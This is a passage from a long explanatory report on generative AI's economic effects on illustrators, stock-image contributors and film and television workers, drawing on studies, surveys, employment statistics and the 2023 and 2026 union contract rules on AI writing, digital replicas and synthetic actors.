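| Illustration | Publishers, advertisers | Often in publishing, less in advertising | Samples for the illustrator, or the finished picture |
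| Concept art | Game and film studios | Rarely, since the public seldom sees it | Rough versions of characters and places |
| Gallery art and crafts | Collectors, visitors to fairs and conventions | Usually | Little |

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, and some described buyers' attitudes to AI. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforce a ban on AI, while advertising clients care less. A scientific illustrator said art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it. Artists who sell directly to the public said that customers avoid AI work and many conventions ban it.

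Pressure to use AI came mostly from employers, who expected it to save time. Freelancers' clients more often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality and reputation. An in-house designer may therefore have less choice about using AI than a freelancer.

### Fast first versions, slow improvement

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, measured how an image generator affects trained illustrators' work. In 2024 they asked 219 professionals and students to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each and cash prizes for the best work. For the second picture, 168 could use Tiamat, a generator similar to Midjourney, and the other 51 again worked without AI. Experts scored the pictures, and snapshots of them taken every 15 minutes, out of 100, without knowing which involved AI.

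Illustrators who used AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that took them an hour without it. Their pictures improved slowly after that, and among people who worked the full 150 minutes, scores with and without AI no longer differed measurably. AI could therefore cut the time for a 53-point picture by three quarters, but it would save no time for a client who wants the best picture a full session can produce. Whether illustration passes the halving test in the exposure ratings depends on how good the picture has to be.

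Access to AI led illustrators to stop 24 minutes earlier on average, and the average quality of their finished work barely changed. Skill also seemed to matter less. Without AI, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.13 among AI users. If that also holds for paid work, clients have less reason to pay more for an experienced illustrator when they need something quick.

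Improvement slows because the remaining work is in the details. A client might ask for the same picture of a woman but with a green coat and her left hand lower. An illustrator can change only those two things, whereas a generator may also alter her face. This is becoming less of a problem. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) describes tools such as ControlNet that give artists increasingly fine control over generated images.

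Consistency across pictures is harder for AI, and a character in a comic or picture book needs the same hair and clothes on every page. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) report in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that on Pixiv, a large Japanese site for anime and manga art, AI produced 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of comics in November 2022. Generators have improved a good deal since then, but inconsistent images were still a common reason AI failed at whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

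People also still rate artists' work as more creative than AI images. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (2026), raters scored drawings by artists, non-artists and an image generator on qualities such as originality and vividness, and human work scored higher. The study tested one family of models, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Artists who adopted image generators

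Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, followed more than 50,000 people on a large art-sharing site, including about 5,800 who had started using image generators. They compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same months. Adopters produced about 25 percent more. Six months after adoption, viewers marked their pictures as favorites on 3 percent of views, up from 2 percent before.

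The adopters' pictures also became more alike in subject and style, although their most unusual subjects became more unusual. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues found that a small group of AI users contributed more new ideas in total because they posted so much, but the share of their works that were new fell. *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, from D&AD, a British organization that gives awards for design and advertising, makes a similar point about commercial work: "Left alone, AI trends toward the average."

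These results are weak evidence about income, because marking a favorite is free. Artists also chose whether to adopt AI, so some adopters may have been in an unusually productive period anyway. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that it did not explain the gains. Even so, very few established artists may benefit. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 percent of the artists who were active before a popular generator came out adopted AI.

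### Artists who compete with AI images

Kim and colleagues studied the other 99.5 percent. In October 2022 the company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at anime-style pictures. Because AI could make single illustrations much more easily than comics, the researchers compared illustrators with comic artists before and after the release.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. Among illustrators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, the fall was 14.3 percent. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, leaving artists with less attention to turn into subscriptions and commissions. Some artists may have posted less because they feared that AI companies would train on their work, but competition from AI images seems to be part of the cause. Uploads fell more among artists who drew characters from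 franchises for which AI users had posted many pictures, such as Pokémon.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) had better evidence on sales in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They studied one of the largest stock image platforms, where customers subscribe for a set number of images and contributors receive a third of the net price. If a $30 plan covers ten images, the contributor earns $1 for each. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would admit AI images as long as contributors labeled them. It barred AI images that show real brands or illustrate the news, mainly because of copyright. This let the researchers compare 1,445 search terms that became open to AI images, such as "tennis ball," with 395 brand names that stayed closed.

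In the open markets, the number of active contributors rose by 88 percent and total sales by about 39 percent. The rest of the results are worse for people who worked without AI:

- The number of these contributors fell by about 22 percent.
- They uploaded about 20 percent fewer new images.
- Sales of images made without AI fell by about 32 percent, converting the researchers' logarithmic estimate into a percentage.

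Sales fell more than the number of contributors, so those who stayed probably sold about an eighth less each. The comparison could exaggerate the harm if photographers moved from the open markets to the closed ones, but the results held up when the researchers used other comparison groups. The data do not show prices for custom work, because the platform charges the same for every image.

A third study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), had a more positive result. After an image-generating model leaked, prices on a Chinese site for commissioned art fell, but orders and total revenue rose, mostly to the benefit of artists already on the site. Demand there was therefore elastic. Artists may still have earned less per hour, since each order paid less.

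The three studies' results may differ because of who used the AI. On the commission site, customers still hired an artist, who could use AI to work faster. On Pixiv and the stock site, most of the AI pictures came from newcomers who competed with the established artists.

### Do buyers avoid images labeled as AI?

Customers of a stock image site bought AI images even though every one was labeled and they could filter them out, so a label alone does not protect human work in stock images.

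The number of human contributors fell by about 20 percent in markets for pictures of people, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal rules helped these contributors, because a picture that shows a recognizable person needs that person's written permission. A photographer can get permission from a model, but it is harder to get for a generated face that happens to resemble someone.

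At the other end of the market, some buyers now look for signs of handwork. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and their agents did well in 2025 because clients wanted visible brushstrokes. The evidence comes from conversations with agents and artists, who have an interest in reporting strong demand, and it doesn't show how many illustrators benefited.

Buyers who want human work also need some way to recognize it. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that this gives reliable proof of origin economic value. At present, artists often have to provide that proof themselves. Some of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey feared false accusations of using AI, and one now records the making of most pieces as proof.

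### Copyright as a limit on what clients buy

A US federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office holds that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the resulting picture. A person who reworks the picture can hold copyright in the parts they added.

How much this matters depends on how the client will use the image. A shop that generates a picture for a one-week sale loses almost nothing if a rival copies it. A toy company that wants exclusive rights to a character has a much stronger reason to pay a person to design it. The rule matters less for logos, because trademark law can protect a logo even if AI generated it.

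Clients also worry about infringing other people's rights. Illustrators sued Stability AI and Midjourney in 2023 for training on their work without permission, and in August 2024 a judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. Kim and colleagues cite a count of at least 40 pending cases worldwide over generative AI and creators' rights. Most of these cases are against AI companies, but a client who publishes a picture that closely copies a protected character could also face a claim.

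Stock agencies sell some protection against copyright risk. Goldberg and Lam describe reputable sourcing and clear copyright as the main things the platform they study offers besides the pictures. According to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023), Shutterstock in 2022 barred uploads of images made with outside AI generators, agreed to work with OpenAI and promised a fund for contributors whose pictures had trained the software. Clients can therefore buy AI images from an established supplier, which makes copyright risk a weaker reason to hire a person.

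Copyright has protected human work most clearly in the brand and news images that the stock platform closed to AI. Human contributors thus kept the part of the market where images sold best. Before the change, 82 percent of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with 24 percent in the other markets.

### Employment and pay

The United States had 270,900 graphic designers in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, and 265,900 in 2024, according to its *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. In the earlier edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 279,800 by 2032. It later projected 271,500 by 2034, 2 percent more than in 2024. Growth accounts for only about 560 of the 20,000 openings it expected each year. The rest come from people leaving the occupation, so employers could cut hiring sharply without laying anyone off.

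Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on graphic design jobs. That is plausible, since freelance design posts fell soon after image generators came out, but the official counts above stop in 2024, so they can't confirm it.

In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2026) compared more and less exposed artistic occupations in US data from 2017 to 2024. Earnings showed little sign of decline through 2023, and the evidence on employment was mixed. In an article for Gallup, Makridis concludes that early data "do not show a collapse in artistic work." The study measures exposure to language models, though, so it could miss harm to illustrators from image generators.

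Over the past ten years, graphic designers' pay fell by 1.2 percent after inflation and fine artists' by 12.1 percent, while pay for web and digital interface designers rose by 17.8 percent. These are official figures compiled by Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the Firefly image generator. Image generators became widely available only in 2022, so they can't explain most of a ten-year trend. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) also reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months and that employers asked for AI skills more explicitly. Adobe has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and six months is too short to rule out seasonal changes in hiring.

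Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-time ones, according to The Daily Cartoonist's (2025) account of the *State of Illustration 2025* report. More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. The rise for full-time illustrators could partly reflect lower earners leaving that group. If five illustrators earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, the median is $40,000. If the lowest earner takes a second job and becomes part-time, the median of the other four is $45,000, even though none of them got a raise.

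### Surveys of lost work and income

In a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 46 percent of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025, according to Beijing News's *AI冲击插画行业* (2026). The Society of Authors found 26 percent in early 2024. Some increase is to be expected even if the rate of loss is steady, because anyone who has ever lost a commission to AI can keep answering yes.

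The work illustrators still get has also changed. Sixty-two percent of respondents had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief or reference material, and 36 percent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Thirty-one percent reported pressure to lower their fees, and 27 percent reported shorter deadlines. More than half said their illustration income had fallen in the past year, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the year. The association blames the weak economy and shrinking creative budgets as well as AI.

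Respondents chose to take part, and the invitation made a biased sample more likely. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* listed lower fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in briefs as effects illustrators were already seeing, and said the results would help inform decision-makers.

Other surveys asked about different kinds of loss. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey of members of Britain's Association of Photographers. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* (2026) covers one by the Nikkei newspaper.

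| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Photographers | About 600 British photographers | Lost work to AI | 58% |
| Association of Illustrators | 549 British illustrators | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly North American | AI has reduced their income | 54% |
| Nikkei | About 300 Japanese visual creators | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 22% |
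| Freelance League of Japan | Japanese creative professionals | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 12% |

The Japanese figures are lower partly because losing a commission does not always reduce a year's income. The photographers, for example, reported a 10 percent rise in income even though most had lost work to AI. In the Nikkei survey, the main reason for falling income was fewer orders from companies, which fits the idea that AI competes most with commercial pictures.

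Only a fifth of the photographers' association's members replied. If none of the others had lost work, the true share would be about 12 percent instead of 58. Jiang and colleagues' sample is also skewed. They recruited partly through one researcher's social network of artists, and 99 percent of respondents disliked generative AI. The surveys are good evidence that many artists have lost commissions to AI, but they can't show what share of the profession has, or how much of the fall in income AI caused.

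## What has happened in film and television production?

Film and video production in the United States employed 36 percent fewer people in February 2026 than in October 2022. AI probably explains little of that decline. More than a third of it happened before the 2023 strikes, when video generators were still crude. Since then, studios have made fewer series and filmed more of them abroad. AI is now spreading in planning, visual effects and dubbing, but many of the people who do that work are freelancers, who are not counted in payroll statistics.

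### What AI does at each stage of a production

Much of the evidence on studios' use of AI comes from *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, a McKinsey report that draws on interviews with more than 20 studio executives, producers, talent agents and others. Interviewees reported potential productivity gains of 5 to 10 percent in some uses, far less than the halving of task time that exposure ratings use as a threshold.

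A language model can draft scenes for screenwriters, summarize submissions for the development staff who assess them, and list the locations, props and shots in a finished script. In 2024 the Swiss director Peter Luisi released *The Last Screenwriter*, a feature film with a script by ChatGPT, and a London cinema canceled the premiere after complaints. The large American studios can't easily release a film like this, because their contract with the writers' union does not recognize AI as a writer.

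Storyboard artists and concept artists draw scenes, characters and places before filming. An image generator can produce dozens of versions in minutes, and McKinsey's interviewees said AI was further along in development and planning than in later stages. One former streaming executive said people now come to pitches with clearer visual plans. Audiences never see these pictures, so small faults matter little. In animation, generated pictures can reach the screen. *The Dog and the Boy* (2023), a three-minute Netflix short made in Japan, used generated backgrounds, and its credits name the background designer as "AI (+Human)."

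Shooting takes the most people, including directors, actors, camera and lighting crews, set builders and makeup artists. AI can't light a set, but a video generator can make some shots that would otherwise need one. In June 2025 Kalshi, a prediction-market company, ran a commercial during the NBA Finals that one filmmaker made with Google's Veo 3 in a few days for about $2,000. Generators still have trouble keeping characters the same from shot to shot, but the commercial was a string of unrelated jokes and didn't need that consistency. McKinsey found that film and series productions use AI less in shooting than in planning or post-production. Executives attributed this to the tools' limits, legal and union protections, and doubts about how viewers would react. One expected savings on scenes such as car chases, which may require closing streets for two months.

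AI speeds up the work of assistant film editors, who sort the footage, more than the work of editors, who choose the takes and set the pace. It can transcribe dialogue, find every shot of a given actor and cut short clips for social media. The television group Banijay has a partnership with Moments Lab, whose software searches video libraries.

In visual effects, 3D modelers build objects, animators move them, and compositors combine them with filmed images. AI can cut an actor out of a background, remove a wire, build a rough model or generate a whole shot. Netflix used it for a collapsing building in *El Eternauta* (2025), an Argentine series that was the company's first to include generated footage in the finished show. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the sequence took a tenth of the time conventional methods would have needed, and that the show could not otherwise have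 afforded it. If so, AI added a shot without taking work from an effects studio. But this is the company's own account of one sequence, and a show with a larger budget might have paid people to make it.

AI can do some of the work of sound editors and designers by generating sound effects. It can also dub dialogue, which voice actors normally record, by making a copy of the original actor's voice speak a language the actor doesn't know. In *The Brutalist* (2024), the filmmakers used voice software to correct some of the vowels in the lead actors' Hungarian. Producers told McKinsey they already use AI for dubbing, which puts foreign-language voice actors among the film workers most at risk.

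Studios have also become more open about their use of AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026) describes partnerships with AI start-ups and growing use of the technology in productions, while the studios insist that the creative process will stay the same.

### Why a film crew is hard to score

Some members of a film crew work at screens and others work on set, so the crew's average exposure to AI describes neither group well. Suppose 15 people in a 100-person crew work at screens, and AI could speed up 60 percent of their tasks but none of anyone else's. The crew's average exposure would be 9 percent, which seems low, even though those 15 people would be about as exposed as many writers and programmers.

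Industry statistics are also an imprecise measure of production jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, the industry employed 39,270 producers and directors and 19,410 actors in 2025, but also 4,060 cashiers and 1,030 projectionists, because it includes cinemas. A caterer or truck driver who works on film sets all year may be counted in another industry.

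Project work is also hard to record. Jobs in film and sound recording averaged 26 hours a week in August 2026, compared with 34.4 across private employers, and many people move between several short jobs a year. Between September and October 2026, the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the industry rose from 10.7 to 19.3 percent, while the number of payroll jobs rose by about 3,000. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that includes few film workers, so a one-month change may mean very little.

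Payroll figures leave out freelancers and can change a lot after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its estimates once a year against tax records (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). In December 2025, *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, put November's jobs at 392,000. After the next annual revision, it showed 349,500 for the same month. Seasonal adjustment accounts for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the revision. A 10 percent error is larger than most of the AI effects economists have looked for.

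### The CVL forecast of disrupted jobs

The most quoted forecast for the industry is *Future Unscripted* (2024), by the Los Angeles consultancy CVL Economics. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023 and estimated that AI would disrupt 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026. Of these, 118,500 were in film, television and animation, or 21.4 percent of the 555,000 jobs it counted there.

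According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), CVL counts a job as "disrupted" if companies consolidate, replace or eliminate a significant number of its tasks. An animator who keeps the job but no longer draws backgrounds could therefore be among the 118,500. CVL made its forecast by combining the executives' expectations with earlier research on which tasks are exposed to AI, so the forecast is partly an exposure score.

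The survey's sponsors had an interest in a high figure. They were the Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonist Society Foundation, according to *Animation Guild Shares Generative AI Economic Impact Study Results*. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, reported that they planned to use the findings in contract negotiations. The survey could still be right, and executives could also have reasons to play down job cuts. Three quarters of respondents said AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division, which is hard to believe because only 25 percent of the firms had an AI program in place. Another 47 percent were planning one or in the early stages. Respondents may have included cuts they expected.

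Between December 2023 and February 2026, payroll jobs in film and video production fell 19 percent, from 227,800 to 185,200. This is close to CVL's forecast of 21 percent, but it does not confirm the forecast until someone shows that AI caused the losses. CVL predicted job changes due to AI, whereas the payroll count includes losses from any cause. CVL also defined the industry much more broadly than the bureau does.

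The survey's predictions about individual roles may prove more useful. About a third of the film and television executives expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modelers within three years. About a quarter named sound designers, compositors and graphic designers, and 15 percent named storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. Across all six industries, 44 percent thought AI would produce convincing foreign-language dubbing by 2026, and studios now use AI for dubbing. CVL also expected the losses to fall mostly on entry-level jobs, as they have in software, but there isn't good enough data on entry-level film workers to check this.

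### Newer estimates of costs and revenue

McKinsey estimates that some form of AI could address about $10 billion of US spending on original film and television in 2030, roughly a fifth of the total. "Address" means only that AI could be involved in the work. If it raised productivity by 10 percent, the top of the current range, on all $10 billion, the saving would be

10 − 10 / 1.1 = $0.9 billion

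That is less than 2 percent of total spending. Larger gains are possible, since the tools have improved and the executives expect AI to spread to shooting and effects. McKinsey did the research itself, drawing partly on its work for video companies, and sells AI services to such clients.

McKinsey expects distributors to keep most of any savings, because seven buyers account for 84 percent of US spending on content. If streaming services keep the money as profit, crews lose hours without gaining new productions. Computer-generated imagery, by contrast, raised audiences' expectations, and the average Hollywood blockbuster's budget has grown by 30 percent over the past two decades.

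McKinsey's largest estimate is that $60 billion a year in revenue could move to different companies within five years of mass adoption. McKinsey applied the average decline in three earlier shifts, such as the one from broadcast television to streaming, to projected revenue. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and revenue that moves to new companies can pay for jobs there, though perhaps fewer. McKinsey calculates that if open video platforms took another 5 percent of US film and television viewing, distributors would lose $13.2 billion while the platforms would gain only $7.5 billion.

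### Production jobs since 2022

Seasonally adjusted payroll jobs in film and video production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The table divides the fall since then into three periods. The last figure, for February 2026, is preliminary.

| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
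| October 2022 to April 2023, before the strikes | 289,100 | 251,800 | −37,300 | 36% |
| April 2023 to February 2024, strikes and partial recovery | 251,800 | 232,800 | −19,000 | 18% |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | 232,800 | 185,200 | −47,600 | 46% |

ChatGPT came out one month after the peak, and no video generator could make usable footage then, so AI can't have caused much of the first drop. The strikes explain the second drop. Writers stopped work in May 2023 and actors in July, and jobs fell to 204,100 in October before recovering. AI could have contributed to the third drop, but two thirds of it had happened by December 2024, before Netflix released its first series with generated footage.

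The decline has since slowed. Film and sound recording together had 337,400 jobs in March 2026, down from 350,700 a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). The total was 321,700 in June, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026). The preliminary total for October was 328,400.

Some of the people who left payrolls may be working for themselves. Film and video employment fell 16 percent between 2022 and 2025 in FRED's *Employment for Information*, an index that includes the self-employed. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell 21 percent over the same years. The two measures don't cover exactly the same businesses, so the gap is only weak evidence of a move to self-employment.

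The data is weakest for visual effects and animation, the parts of film most exposed to AI. Most of these artists are self-employed, so the figures above would barely change if a studio stopped sending shots to freelance compositors.

### Strikes, streaming budgets and filming abroad

Streaming services ordered far more series than they could sustain. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports Los Angeles County figures showing that the number of US streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. That 23 percent drop would eliminate many jobs even if every crew stayed the same size.

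Los Angeles County's film and television industry had 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3 percent from its 2022 peak. The county's report attributes more than three quarters of the fall in local film production to lost market share, meaning films were made elsewhere. Other states can't have gained much of that work, because average production employment nationwide fell by 31 percent between 2022 and 2025, nearly as much as in Los Angeles.

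Much of the work has moved abroad. A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions found that the share of major studios' films shot at least partly in the US fell from 66 to 54 percent, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). The share of cast and crew working on those films fell much further, from 72 to 43 percent, so the productions that left were probably the larger ones. If the studios' total employment stayed the same, 40 percent fewer people would be working on films shot in the US. In television, the share of cast and crew fell from 86 to 58 percent, which would mean a third fewer people. The unions have an interest in these findings because they want government action to keep production in the country, but Los Angeles County's figures are consistent with their account. Los Angeles gained market share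 only in films with budgets under $20 million.

Mergers have added to the losses. According to Hall, a separate report estimated that Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles at risk, many of them in corporate and technology departments.

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) makes the main argument for a larger effect of AI. Every digital part of the arts is losing jobs, including publishing, broadcasting and film, while in-person entertainment is growing. Politano adds that media companies have reasons to hide their use of AI, since it could anger audiences and weaken their copyrights. But Politano acknowledges that the same pattern in jobs would appear if viewers were moving from television to social media. The job losses in film production also include set builders and camera operators, whose tasks AI has not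 taken over.

Productivity figures could mislead in the same way. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21 percent in 2023, a year when strikes stopped much of the filming. Labor input fell by 15 percent while companies went on selling work they had already finished, so the rise is not evidence of a large gain from new technology.

These studies count productions or total jobs, so none of them can detect AI shrinking a crew. If effects-heavy films now need 300 compositors instead of 350, the number of films stays the same, and much larger job losses make the loss of compositors hard to see in the totals. Film's payroll data rule out AI as the main cause of the decline since 2022, but AI could still be a serious problem for particular occupations.

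### What the writers' contract says about AI

AI was a central issue in both 2023 strikes. The 2023 contract of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, set four main limits on AI. AI can't count as a writer. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. A studio must tell a writer when the material it provides is AI-generated, a rule also described in The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. That material can't reduce the writer's credit or rights, so a studio gains little by generating a first draft and hiring someone to fix it.

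The 2023 contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the guild kept the right to challenge the practice, as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted. The new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the 2023 rules and adds one on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system has to notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment, but the rule does not guarantee writers any money.

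These rules protect a writer's credit and pay on each script, but they don't require studios to order scripts. In its summary, the guild attributes the drop in jobs to an "industry contraction."

### Consent and pay for actors' digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a real actor's face, body or voice. The 2023 contract of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, requires informed consent and pay for replicas of members, living or dead. A producer who uses a replica made during an actor's employment generally has to pay the actor for the days they would have worked. The rule does not provide pay for the camera operators and makeup artists who would also have worked on those days.

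In 2026 SAG-AFTRA members approved a new agreement, which runs to June 2030, with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes:

- A replica that a producer makes from ordinary film footage, without scanning the actor, now has the same protection as a scanned one.
- If a producer uses a replica that it did not make itself, the actor receives at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a live performance would earn them. In 2023 the pay was open to negotiation.
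- For productions that start filming from July 2027, a producer needs the actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. The 2023 contract allowed this without consent.
- Producers can't use replicas to replace striking actors.

The dubbing rule gives control to the original actor but doesn't help the French or Japanese voice actor who would have recorded the part. Under the television animation contract described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), voice actors can earn residuals from foreign versions made by altering their performance.

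### Actors who do not exist

The agreement has separate rules for "synthetics", AI-generated characters meant to pass as human performers without resembling any identifiable person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" whose 2025 debut the union protested. The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic. In the new one, producers also state that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. According to the Association of Talent Agents, producers must show that value over what a replica of a real actor could do, and an arbitrator can award more than the actor's lost pay if they break the rules.

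How much protection this gives depends on what arbitrators accept as "significant value", a phrase that is still untested. The hardest question may be whether cost savings count, since the main attraction of a synthetic performer is that it doesn't need a salary.

Prizes are another incentive to hire people. Synthetic actors can't win Oscars, and screenplays must be "human-authored" to be eligible, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). These rules matter for prestige films but very little for commercials, such as the one Kalshi made for $2,000. The two unions' contracts also cover only writers and performers, and bind only the companies that sign them. AI can already do more of the work of compositors, concept artists and sound editors, who are covered by other unions' contracts or by none.
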